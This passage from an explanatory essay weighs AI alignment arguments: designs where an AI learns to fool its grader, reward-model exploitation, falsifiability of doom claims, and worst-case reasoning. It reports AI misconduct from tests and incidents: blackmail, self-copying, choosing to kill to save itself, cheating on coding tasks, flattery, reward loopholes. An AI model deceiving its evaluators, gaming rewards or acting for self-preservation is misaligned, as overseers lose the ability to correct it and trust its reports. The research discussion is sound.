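Arbital supports his view. It distinguishes between security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that keeps out a superintelligence, and considers the last unobtainable. If someone asked a security professional for an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, the right answer according to Arbital would be "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Arbital says the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to hurt people.

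Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that people should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. The omnipotence test is one application. Another is that the AI should want its safety measures to work, so that it would help repair a broken off switch instead of taking advantage of it. Yudkowsky compares a design that violates the principle to a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator that cools the bread.

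The argument for worst-case design therefore assumes that careless design tends to produce an adversary and that looking for flaws as an attacker would is a good way to prevent this, but not that an adversary exists at the outset. Arbital concedes that its mindset differs from that of computer security, because the AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, though it calls this "a large 'if'".

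### An AI set against its examiner

In 2022, Alex Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, described a common type of design that violates the principle. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, rates them, for example by how many diamonds each plan is likely to produce. The actor's only aim is to get the highest possible rating. A plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous rating serves that aim better than a plan that would actually make diamonds. The designers have therefore built an attacker into the system and have to hope that the grader can withstand it.

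Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard or about her opinion of how hard he works. At first he studies either way. But the boy who cares about her opinion starts to notice what else affects it. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so he spends more time near the gym teacher and less on his work. If he became far more intelligent than her, he might discover that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard would make her rate him at 10 million instead of the usual eight or nine.

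This gets worse as the actor considers more plans, because the highest-rated of many options tends to be overrated, an effect called the optimiser's curse. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the top-rated plan will be overrated by about 1.5 points on average when there are ten plans, 3.2 when there are 1,000 and 4.9 when there are a million. Real graders can also make much larger mistakes. If one plan in a million exploits a flaw that earns it a rating of 10 million, a person who considers five plans will almost certainly miss it, but a search through ten million random plans has a better than 99.99% chance of finding at least one.

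Turner doubts that a smarter grader would solve the problem. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but he argues that this stops being true when the actor inventing the plan knows how the grader works and designs the plan to mislead it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent.

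But Turner blames this problem on the design, and does not think every intelligent system must have it. The boy who cares about working hard also has exploitable flaws in his judgement, but he has no reason to look for them himself. Turner advises making an AI care about diamonds directly instead of about anyone's evaluation of its plans. A critic objected that installing exactly the right goal is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. The reply was that the goal need not be exactly right. An AI with a decent person's values could be good enough even if those values were imperfect, whereas a small flaw in a grader can be fatal if the actor is searching for it.

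People disagree about whether a capable AI can plan without looking for such flaws. In an online discussion, one reader described a standard design in which one network predicts what will happen, a second suggests actions and a third scores the results. The program simulates many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the best score. If some strange outcome would get an undeserved high score, the search will tend to find it. The reader could not think of a serious design for superhuman AI that avoided this, but made an exception for the language models of the time, which did not plan this way. Developers have since trained language models to carry out long tasks by rewarding them for success, so the exception now covers less.

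Another reader replied that people plan by using methods that have worked for them before, rather than by scoring every imaginable plan and accepting the best one. An AI that had often succeeded in making diamonds by studying geology would study more geology, and would have no particular reason to look for a loophole in its own idea of a diamond.

### Training as a search

Pope is right that gradient descent does not adapt to developers' methods from one training run to the next, but it can adapt to their measurements within a single run. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people will like. Gradient descent then adjusts the language model's weights to raise the predicted rating. Even if the reward model judges 99% of ordinary answers correctly, it may rate some of the other 1% too highly, and training will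 favour more answers like those. In the end, the reward model could be wrong about most of what the language model writes. The effect is the same as when attackers adapt to a filter, although nobody set out to find a flaw.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, says an AI is more likely to exploit a flaw in a "helper" model if developers train the AI directly on the helper's output, or if the AI understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the AI's training has little to do with what the helper measures, for example if the helper only inspects the AI's internal workings for signs of unwanted goals. Developers can therefore reduce the risk that an AI will exploit a check by keeping the check's results out of training.

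Some researchers think that an adversary could arise during training, as a process inside the half-trained network that manipulates the rest of the network's training for its own ends. Pope doubts this, because he thinks the argument depends on unproven claims about what gradient descent favours, and that such a process would have few ways to influence training.

John Wentworth described "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search process and take it over. Somebody then constructed an example in which gradient descent formed one, though under conditions very unlike ordinary training. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini increased the example's dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still tiny compared with a real network. The results were very different, and were weak evidence that demons become rarer as dimensions increase. Researchers disagreed about what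 this meant. Pope regards such disagreement as typical of alignment, whereas in computer security it is usually clear whether someone has broken a system.

### A low failure rate without an adversary

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, took a middle position in a 2019 online discussion. The opening post argued that understanding AI better might make it more useful without making it more secure. It compared developers to guards who can watch prisoners in only one office block, so that prisoners who mean to escape will dig their tunnel from another.

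Shah objected to starting with AI systems that, like prisoners, want to escape. He would rather make AI systems that try to do what people want. If that failed, people could keep AI from becoming too powerful or decide not to build it. He thought trying to secure a hostile and far more powerful system should be the last resort.

He accepted that his own approach would still need some of the caution of security work. If developers used a detector to catch hostile tendencies in an AI before they became dangerous, nothing would be trying to fool it yet. But if the detector failed by chance, the AI it missed might become an adversary, making the failure hard to correct. Developers would therefore need a very low failure rate, but only against accidents. This makes alignment less like cryptography and more like aviation, where engineers aim for extremely rare failures without treating the weather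 as an adversary.

By this standard, Pope's 99% is less reassuring. If each training run has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile AI, the chance of getting at least one in 100 runs is about 63%, the same as for Shlegeris's hundred small dangers. To keep that chance below 1%, developers would need a failure rate of at most about one in 10,000 runs. The chance of a catastrophe is lower than 63%, since many of the hostile AIs might be too weak to do lasting harm. The 63% figure also assumes that the runs are independent. If there is instead a 1% chance that the method has a flaw that makes every run produce a hostile AI, the risk stays at 1% over 100 runs, but cross-checking the models would do little to reduce it.

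A participant explaining MIRI's position replied to Shah that Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid creating powerful adversaries. But Yudkowsky didn't believe this would be easy, and he wanted a method that would still work if people ended up with a much more powerful search than they intended. Shah agreed that such a method would be preferable, other things being equal, but expected it to take a lot more time and effort.

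Shah also had reasons to expect fewer extreme results than Yudkowsky did. He thought that useful AI would have to learn common sense, including the fact that people don't want to die, and that it might be uncertain about its goal. Such uncertainty would discourage extreme plans, which tend to be good for only a few goals. For example, an AI might consider ten goals equally likely to be the right one. If an extreme plan is worth 100 points under one goal and −50 under each of the other nine, its expected value is −35. A modest plan worth 5 points under every goal has an expected value of 5, so the AI would prefer it. This protection fails if the AI is confident of the wrong goal, or if the right one is not among the ten.

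Finally, Shah hoped that AI would first fail in survivable ways, so people would learn which situations they had overlooked. He said his whole argument assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump.

### How wide the target is

A critic commenting on Pope's post objected that AI is itself intelligent, so it made no sense to treat malicious users as the only intelligent threat. The critic added that today's alignment methods might work only because the models are not thinking about them. Pope replied that the laws governing training are not "thinking back", but that a misaligned AI would be, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. The critic agreed, and also accepted that training is not trying to trick anybody. Another reader noted that this leaves open whether the minds that training creates will try to trick people.

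The two still disagreed about how hard it is to avoid creating an adversary. Developers choose the training data and a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The critic thought most choices that produced a powerful AI would produce a misaligned one, so developers needed a security mindset when choosing. Pope thought it was much easier to make choices that produced an aligned AI. He pointed to research on the language model RoBERTa, which tended to learn misleading shortcuts from a small set of examples if it had been trained on little text beforehand, but learned the intended linguistic rule if it had been trained on more. He took this as a sign that large models are getting better at inferring what developers want from limited instructions.

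Pope also thinks that realistic training can reach only a small part of the space of possible minds. Researchers have trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers, and powerful AI systems learn largely from human writing, which should make them more like people. The critic did not think this refuted Yudkowsky. Even if minds varied in only 40 ways, humans might differ from one another in only three of them, which would leave plenty of room for AI systems unlike any human.

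Pessimists often use evolution as an example of a search that produced the wrong goals. Pope thinks the comparison is misleading. Natural selection shaped the genes that set up the human brain's learning process, but it could not correct what each person learned, and early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Developers adjust a model's learned behaviour directly, and the model will probably have a concept of human values. People like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, so for Pope the lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He admits that this is not easy. Commenters replied that when an AI works in the outside world, developers no longer choose what to reward case by case and, like evolution, have to rely on a mechanism set up in advance.

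The critic also asked whether methods that stop a chatbot from offending its users would stop an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients. Pope expected this to depend on whether the model plans in words that accurately describe the molecules it designs. If it does, training that constrains its words will also constrain its molecules. If the words don't match the molecules, the training may have little effect on the molecules, but planning in words won't help the model design them either. Researchers can investigate both cases with models that are not hostile. Neither case covers a model that understands exactly what its molecules do and deliberately misdescribes them.

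## Whether worst-case claims can be refuted

A model that hid what it was doing would also hide the evidence for any theory about it. Critics suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares could explain away anything such a model did or failed to do. Security researchers have faced a similar suspicion about their advice, and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research formalized it in a short proof.

### Why fifteen quiet years refute nothing

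*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes necessary claims ("Without X, the system is unsafe") from sufficient claims ("With X, the system is safe"). People often confuse the two.

The rule that a secure password must have more than six characters states a necessary condition. Refuting it would require a secure password of six characters or fewer, but nobody can observe that a password is secure, because "secure" means that no thief will ever guess it. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in the rule can reply that a thief could still guess it.

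In the general proof, Y is the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and X is the set of systems with some recommended feature. If that feature is necessary, all of Y lies inside X, so a counterexample would be a system in Y but outside X. Watching a system fail shows that it is not in Y, but no observation can show that a system is in Y, since it may fail tomorrow. No observation can therefore supply the counterexample, whatever X is. This applies equally to the advice on a bank's website and to an arbitrary claim such as "every secure password contains the word rhubarb."

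If X is sufficient for Y, then every X is a Y, so a single X that is not a Y refutes the claim. For example, if a thief guesses a password that contains "rhubarb", then containing "rhubarb" is not sufficient to make a password secure.

The same evidence can support both the claim that a precaution is sufficient for safety and the claim that it is necessary, so it is easy to slip from one to the other. When thieves guess a lot of short passwords, their success fits both the claim that long passwords are safe and the claim that only long passwords are safe. Someone who has moved from the first claim to the second will never observe anything that leads them to move back.

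Herley considers several ways to make security claims refutable. Adding a deadline works, because anyone can refute "A thief will guess this password within a year" by waiting a year. Herley also considers redefining security, which doesn't solve the problem. Designers can list goals and check that a system meets them, but if they add that meeting the goals is necessary for avoiding theft, that claim still can't be refuted. They can also call a system insecure if a theft *can* happen, whether or not it ever will, but nobody can observe that a theft cannot happen either.

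Mathematical proof doesn't help with claims that a defence is necessary, because a proof about security has to start from assumptions about the attacker. Some assumptions limit what he can do, for example that he cannot factor a very large number. Designers use these to work out which defences are enough, and if one is wrong, a successful attack tends to expose the mistake eventually. Other assumptions give him abilities, for example that he has a copy of the password file. Designers use these to work out which defences are needed. If one of these is wrong, nothing happens, just as nothing happens when the defences work, so the mistake can last forever.

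None of this counts against the reductions cryptographers use. The proof for Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line, shows that the method is sufficient for sharing a key if a certain problem is hard, but nobody claims it is the only way to do so.

### The ratchet

Herley's main worry is a practical one, that the list of defences only gets longer. A new attack, or a new idea for one, can justify adding a defence, but no observation can show that an old defence was unnecessary.

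Herley found no organisation that backed the usual password rules with evidence of better outcomes. The US government's computer emergency team called its rules "tips", and a well-known web security body called its own "best practices". Herley regards such labels as a way to avoid making any claim. The rules may still be useful, but nobody gets feedback on whether they are. Nobody can rank them either, because each rests on its own untested assumption. A survey of 231 security experts found wide disagreement about which advice was important. People who treat every sufficient measure as necessary may demand the impossible, such as memorising a different random password for each of 100 accounts.

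In practice, security measures are sometimes dropped, because people can observe a measure's drawbacks even if they cannot observe that it is unnecessary. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised organisations to stop making users change their passwords regularly. Many users had responded to the rule by making small, predictable changes.

A more modest claim, that a measure improves security, can be hard to refute. Researchers can compare people who use the measure with people who don't, but if they find no difference, a defender of the measure can reasonably explain this in several ways. The measure may help only in an emergency that didn't occur during the study, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the weakness because they had an easier way in. Or the attack may be too rare to show up. If it hits one user in a million each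 year and the measure halves that rate, researchers would have to follow around 50 million users in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Each excuse may be true, but if the defender can always use one of them, no result can count against the measure. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A defender of lifeboats would claim that when ships sink, passengers survive more often on those with lifeboats, and the claim would be wrong if they did not.

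A worst-case claim can be refuted only if its conditions are definite. Herley warns against phrases such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because any failed attack can be explained by saying the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare such vague claims to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Scotsmen who take it plain count as support, but no Scotsman can be a counterexample, because one who adds sugar isn't considered a true Scotsman. Herley and van Oorschot recommend saying what evidence would refute a claim, partly because this forces people to work out what they are claiming.

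### The same proof applied to AI

Herley does not discuss AI, but his proof applies to any system that is supposed to stay safe indefinitely. "This design is safe" is a sufficient claim. An AI built to the design can refute it by misbehaving, and a breaker in the Alignment Research Center's game can challenge it earlier by describing a plausible way the design could fail. "Any superintelligence built without a solution of this kind will kill everyone" is a necessary claim. To refute it, somebody would have to build a superintelligence without the solution and watch it forever to confirm that it never kills anyone. If the claim included a deadline, the wait would be shorter, but the test would still require doing what the claim warns against.

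Worst-case claims in AI safety are harder to support than those in security in one respect. Thieves regularly confirm claims that a system is insecure, and those confirmations are a reason to take the next such claim seriously. Claims about extinction can't gain credibility this way, because nobody would be left to record that one had come true.

Herley's distinction between limits and powers also applies to claims about AI. "No AI can design a dangerous virus without years of laboratory work" describes a limit, and one AI that did it in a week would refute it. "A superintelligence will find a way around any obstacle" describes a power. In replies like the one Soares gave Khlaaf and Xing, great intelligence protects the claim from refutation in the same way as "sufficiently motivated", because any AI that gets stuck can be called not intelligent enough.

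Worst-case designers can assume such powers without predicting them, as Yudkowsky does in his omnipotence test. A designer whose design passes the test has shown something about that design. But the further claim that every design that fails will lead to disaster is again a necessary claim, which no observation could refute.

Some claims about AI already have the form that Herley recommends. FAR AI's researchers expect an AI to exploit a helper model's flaws more often if developers train the AI directly on the helper's output. Anyone can test this by training one group of models on that output and another group without it, then counting the exploits in each. If the counts are the same, the claim is wrong for models of that kind. A pessimist who wants to convince sceptics needs more claims like this one, which people can test before a superintelligence exists.

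### Friendly behaviour as evidence

Barnett and colleagues consider Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of how training shapes an AI's goals "functionally unfalsifiable", and want them to make claims that could be refuted. According to the theory, a mature AI's preferences are almost impossible to predict and almost certain to conflict with people's. Barnett and colleagues would expect people to catch AIs with such preferences plotting. They pointed out in November 2025 that millions of people used AI every day, in all sorts of situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever caught it planning to kill everyone.

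Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered that developers keep training a model until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness is not much evidence of its goals. Barnett and colleagues object that the same doubt could be raised about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, but most people still eat the cookies.

In a passage-by-passage reply to their essay, the LessWrong user S.K. attributed the lack of plots by AI models to the models' weakness, arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people.

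If that is right, a million pleasant conversations favour neither hypothesis. Anyone who gave hostility a 1% chance beforehand should still give it 1%. The cookie example doesn't change this, since people trust the colleague mainly because of what they already knew. Office workers have eaten a great many cookies, very few of which were poisoned. Nobody has comparable experience of machines cleverer than people. Barnett explained in a 2024 online discussion that he starts from the long record of new technologies that did not end in disaster.

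So the two sides disagree mostly about prior probabilities. In a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one of its defenders said that such a sceptic should say "My prior is low" rather than "The evidence isn't convincing", since weak evidence for a claim is not in itself a reason to think it false. Another participant replied that he counts it against a position when somebody writes a whole book for it and still fails to supply convincing evidence. His reply is reasonable if good evidence would be easy to find were the position true, but the defender thought that in this case it would not be.

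The stalemate depends on assuming that the hostile AI never gives itself away. Suppose it does so once in a million conversations, and that people notice each time. Its chance of getting through ten million conversations undetected is then about one in 22,000, so a clean record of that length would be strong evidence against hostility. Pessimists could make their theory testable by saying how well they expect an AI of a given ability to hide its aims.

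One reader objected to the demand for data altogether in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. He called it silly to answer a logical argument about a future system by saying that there is no empirical evidence. If he can think of a strategy for deceiving trainers that current models cannot carry out, he considers that enough reason to worry that later models might.

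An argument that AI will deceive its trainers can be a fair reason to worry, but logic alone can't establish how likely the deception is. Herley and van Oorschot explain that a deduction only brings out what its premises already contain. Newton's law for falling bodies ignores air resistance, which is fine for a brick but badly wrong for a feather, and we can only learn which case is which by experiment. The argument about deception likewise needs premises about what training does to a network, and researchers can test some of these on existing networks.

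### Six failures and two theories

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some data. In an online appendix to their book, which Barnett and colleagues quote, they list six failures of recent models:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-copying programs in tests.
- Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had made up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
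- Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The appendix says that these cases look just like what the theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that they are all distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that a theory of "human drives" fits the cases better, and add that such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people.

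S.K. responded with a stranger example. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and Claude models showed a similar fascination. S.K. considers this an alien drive that nobody can explain. Grok had reportedly been instructed only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and few people would read that as a request to imitate Hitler. An xAI employee wrote the instruction, not a hostile user. This weakens another argument in the essay, that models act strangely mainly when someone chooses their inputs to provoke them.

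Both theories fit all six cases because neither side had said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. Barnett and colleagues could count even the spirals as human, since mystics have been drawing them for thousands of years. Models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person once did. And if "alien" only means unintended by the developers, every fault counts as alien.

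S.K. also doubts that the distinction matters, because aligning an AI with human drives might be no easier than keeping the Germans from Nazism. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another reader replied that this may be a good argument, but it is not the one Yudkowsky and Soares make.

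The list is better evidence against a third theory, that it is easy to make AI nice. Someone who held a simple form of that theory would not have expected a company to release a model that praised Hitler. But Barnett and colleagues believe that developers find and correct such faults. That view is compatible with any number of faults, as long as each new model has fewer than the last.

One reader was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would think the same if none of the six had happened. If so, they cannot use the six as support. Suppose a person gives a theory a 50% chance and thinks it 80% likely that failures of this kind will turn up. If seeing them would raise his confidence to 55%, then seeing none must lower it to 30%, because the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must equal his original 50% (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 30% = 50%). Alex Turner used the same rule in 2024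 to argue that MIRI's theory must have been falsifiable all along. He reasoned that MIRI's researchers had become more confident over the years, so they must have seen something that raised their confidence, and the opposite observation would have lowered it. He complained that people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny this.

Somebody replied that a mathematician can learn a new fact overnight without observing anything. People can become more confident by thinking, but outsiders can examine their reasons only as arguments. People who rely on such reasons should not also present chatbot failures as confirmation.

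### Proof of concept

Hackers have a rule, usually shortened to "PoC or GTFO", that anyone who reports a flaw should supply a proof of concept (a working demonstration that exploits it) or go away. Some critics want alignment researchers to adopt this rule. They would give no credit for describing a failure until somebody had produced it, preferably in a released product but at least in a toy program.

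Their reason is that warnings take little effort and carry little risk. A security expert who correctly calls a danger unimportant gets no praise, because in retrospect it seems obvious. If he wrongly calls it important, everyone has forgotten in three years. He therefore has an incentive to list everything that could go wrong and take the credit for whatever does. Building a demonstration takes more effort, and much of the work is finding out that one had misunderstood the problem.

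Applied literally, the rule would require a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence. One commenter welcomed more demonstrations but said he would not want that one. He suggested a milder version, in which people would either demonstrate the problem or admit that they are unsure.

Security professionals don't follow the strict rule consistently. OpenBSD's developers, for instance, fix crashes without waiting for an exploit. It makes sense to ask for a demonstration before believing that a flaw is serious, but a flaw that is easy to fix may be worth fixing before anyone knows how serious it is.

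The rule also needs agreement about what counts as a demonstration. One defender of the security mindset cited small changes to images that fool programs that recognise handwritten digits, hidden instructions in a text that can hijack a chatbot, and simple tricks that beat programs that play Go better than any human. His opponent said that none of these was an example of misalignment, except possibly the hidden instructions, and that ordinary engineering seemed to be solving that problem. The reader who defended logical arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that even when researchers produce the behaviour they warned of, people dismiss the experiment as a toy or say the researchers provoked it. A sceptic who rejects every small demonstration as artificial and accepts only a real disaster makes his own view as hard to refute as the one he criticises. Herley's remedy would help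 here too, if the sceptic said in advance which experiment would change his mind.

Demonstrations of danger can also mislead because people notice them more readily than reassuring results. Far fewer people seem to have read about Ulisse Mini's mildly reassuring follow-up on "optimization demons" than about the original experiment. One critic took this as a sign that alignment researchers share evidence of danger and overlook evidence of safety.

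Cryptography grew through demonstrations, each an attack on a particular claim of safety. Bleichenbacher and Kocher could show that a system leaked secrets because someone had built it and claimed it was secure. Alignment researchers also give critics a specific claim to attack when they propose a training method or, like Christiano, bet that they can estimate a network's failures from its weights. Those who say only that every method will fail can support this by breaking methods one at a time, but they propose nothing for others to attack.

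### Whether unfalsifiability cuts both ways

Confirming that AI will be safe is no easier than refuting the claim that it will be fatal. Herley's proof starts from the fact that nobody can observe safety, so no observation can prove the optimists right. Their claim can be refuted, though, which is a merit by Popper's standard.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former researcher at OpenAI, disputed this in the 2024 discussion in which Barnett explained his starting point. MIRI had announced a campaign to stop the development of more powerful AI, and Barnett complained that its researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, so the rival is unfalsifiable too. He argued that if theories of doom and theories of safety make the same predictions until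 it is too late, that is unfortunate but no reason to prefer the theories of safety.

Another participant offered a counterexample. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he will never return, but if he doesn't, that does not refute the theory that he will return some day. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against the second theory, and that after enough such days it is as good as refuted.

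He is right only if the believers commit to a rate. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one on which there is a 10% chance each year that an AI will openly try to seize power, and one on which no AI ever will. After ten years without an attempt, the first theory's probability has fallen from 50% to about 26%. But if its supporters never named a rate, they can always say the time has not come. Herley makes the same exception in his proof, which holds "unless an interval is specified". Many predictions of AI disaster come with no interval, or with one that begins when an AI becomes powerful enough, and nobody has defined how powerful that is.

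Kokotajlo also argued that hardly any theory is falsifiable in the strict sense of contradicting some possible observation. Mainstream cosmology gives a tiny probability to random fluctuations producing a brain with any given experiences, so no observation could strictly rule it out. His opponent thought physicists could assume they are not such brains. This part of the dispute is mostly about what "falsifiable" means. Kokotajlo's more useful suggestion was to judge people instead of theories. Fortune tellers avoid saying anything that could turn out wrong, while good forecasters look for points on which they disagree with others and offer to bet. By that test, he thought MIRI's researchers were better than the average intellectual and worse than some others who worry about AI.

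### Predicting the end but not the middle

Yudkowsky's own defence is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it, which is true in some cases. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will still be intact after an hour is about one in 10^18. Similarly, a person who cannot guess a single move by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing to it.

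Barnett didn't deny that such cases exist. He said that chemists can predict where a reaction will end up because they have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no such reason to expect AI to lead to one particular outcome however people develop it. Physicists know the half-life of an atom because they have watched other atoms of the same kind decay, and people can expect Stockfish to win because it has won a great many games. The chess example also applies only if humans and AI are two players in a game that only one can win, and the AI wants to win.

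Another participant observed that a correct theory of how a process ends usually implies something, if not everything, about its earlier stages. Climate scientists who make forecasts for 2100 also make them for 2040 and 2070, even though they can't say whether it will rain in two months. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where other astronomers will see it next week, even if he doesn't know its colour. By this reasoning, pessimists should make some prediction that follows from their theory of how training shapes goals and not from the optimists' theory, but they needn't say when an AI will first be able to do a plumber's job.

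A defender of MIRI gave Leonardo da Vinci as an exception. Leonardo expected people to fly one day because birds do, centuries before anyone built a working aircraft, though he was wrong about the wings. Similarly, the defender argued, human brains show that intelligence is possible, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He was objecting to the claim that disaster is more than 80% likely this century unless the whole world pauses, and the analogy with birds doesn't help establish that probability.

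### How earlier predictions fared

One participant checked MIRI's record by extracting the predictions from its first blog post, from 2007. They were that an AI would be able to do interesting things over the internet without a robot body, earn money, be charismatic, prove famous theorems and cure diseases. He thought these had aged very well, and few people believed them in 2007. But they are all about what an AI *can* do, so the prediction about charisma would still stand even if today's models had none.

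More specific expectations did worse. According to one critic, Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program without enormous computing power, and he dismissed the neural networks that all leading AI systems now use. Barnett and colleagues add that he and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make capable language models behave in a friendly way. A commenter compared MIRI to the physicists who correctly predicted the Higgs boson but also expected evidence for supersymmetry, a more ambitious theory that experiments have so far failed to support. MIRI was right that AI would become one of the most important technologies of the century and might arrive soon, but that is only weak evidence for its other claims.

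The charge of unfalsifiability exasperated one of MIRI's defenders. MIRI had predicted that AI as capable as people was coming and would kill everyone. Most others said that it was not coming, and would not kill everyone if it did. Now that they accept the first prediction, they dismiss the second as untestable. His complaint is partly fair, because a group that was right when most people were wrong deserves a hearing. But the success of the first prediction was evidence about how fast AI would improve, and the second depends on what goals AI will have.

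Some people also credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would exploit loopholes in its instructions. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum traced the discovery to earlier experiments. In 1998, two researchers described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the reward repeatedly. In 2004, another group reported on a Lego robot that was rewarded for staying on a track it was supposed to follow. It learned to drive up and down the same straight stretch. MIRI was founded in 2000, after the bicycle experiment, so the idea didn't originate there. The experiments do support the part of MIRI's argument about optimisation pressure, because the programs found flaws in the reward without any malice. But optimists such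 as Barnett and colleagues accept that AI exploits its rewards, so the experiments don't help decide between their view and MIRI's.

A more pessimistic participant, when asked for predictions that followed from his own model, said that there would still be no clear theory of alignment and that experts would keep agreeing about things without good enough reasons. Nobody has refuted either prediction, but many optimists would have predicted the same.

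Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said he wouldn't, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions for the next several years and explained the models behind them. Kokotajlo replied that his own views were much like MIRI's, only less extreme. He thought it less than 50% likely that AI would literally kill everyone, but more than 50% likely that something comparably bad would happen.

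## Whether worst-case reasoning leads to paralysis

People who cannot refute a warning still have to decide how much to give up because of it. Critics fear that anyone who reasons from the worst case will have to give up everything, because people can always imagine another disaster. Bruce Schneier, whose essay about mailed ants popularised the security mindset, is one of these critics.

### Any position or its opposite

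Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects to imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. After a panel of experts at a security conference described nightmare scenarios such as attacks on the power grid, the financial system and communications networks, he answered later that day, "My nightmare scenario is that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios." He argues that people who reason this way ignore the benefits of an action and expect whoever proposes it to prove that the nightmare is impossible. They also treat ignorance as grounds for alarm, because the less they know about a threat, the more they can imagine.

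His most damaging objection is that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. Planes that fly near volcanic ash might crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs may arrive too late for transplant patients. In AI, worst-case thinking can justify stopping development for fear of a misaligned superintelligence, or speeding it up for fear that a hostile government will build one first.

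This doesn't contradict what Schneier wrote about the car dealership, since he never insisted that the dealer fix the security hole. He also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo, which helps the pessimists about AI because few changes would be larger than building a superintelligence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about regulation. Many environmental treaties and laws contain some form of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. A group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, calling for precautions even where nobody had established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever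 proposes the activity.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that regulators need not wait for certainty and that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster can make sense. He rejects the strong form of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all." Keeping a new drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with their disease. If the principle forbids any step that might cause harm, it forbids approving the drug, banning it and doing nothing.

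Sunstein thinks the strong form seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a benefit, and they assume nature is safer than technology. They also worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and neglect others, such as heat waves. A person who compares a vivid story of human extinction with a vague hope of better medicine may be making the same mistakes.

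Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011), treating it as a rule about who has to provide evidence. Companies must research the risks of what they want to sell and show that it is safe. Read this way, the principle doesn't forbid everything, because a company that meets this requirement can go ahead. But if companies must prove that no disaster is possible, none of them can, and Sunstein's objection applies again.

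### When every safeguard is necessary

Worst-case reasoning can also lead to paralysis when people demand too many good precautions. Herley shows how this happens when they mistake sufficient measures for necessary ones. Suppose each of several measures is enough to stop one kind of attack. If all of them were necessary, every secure system would have them, so a designer could insist on the full list without rejecting any secure system. But if they are only sufficient, it may be impossible for any system to have them all, even though many secure systems exist.

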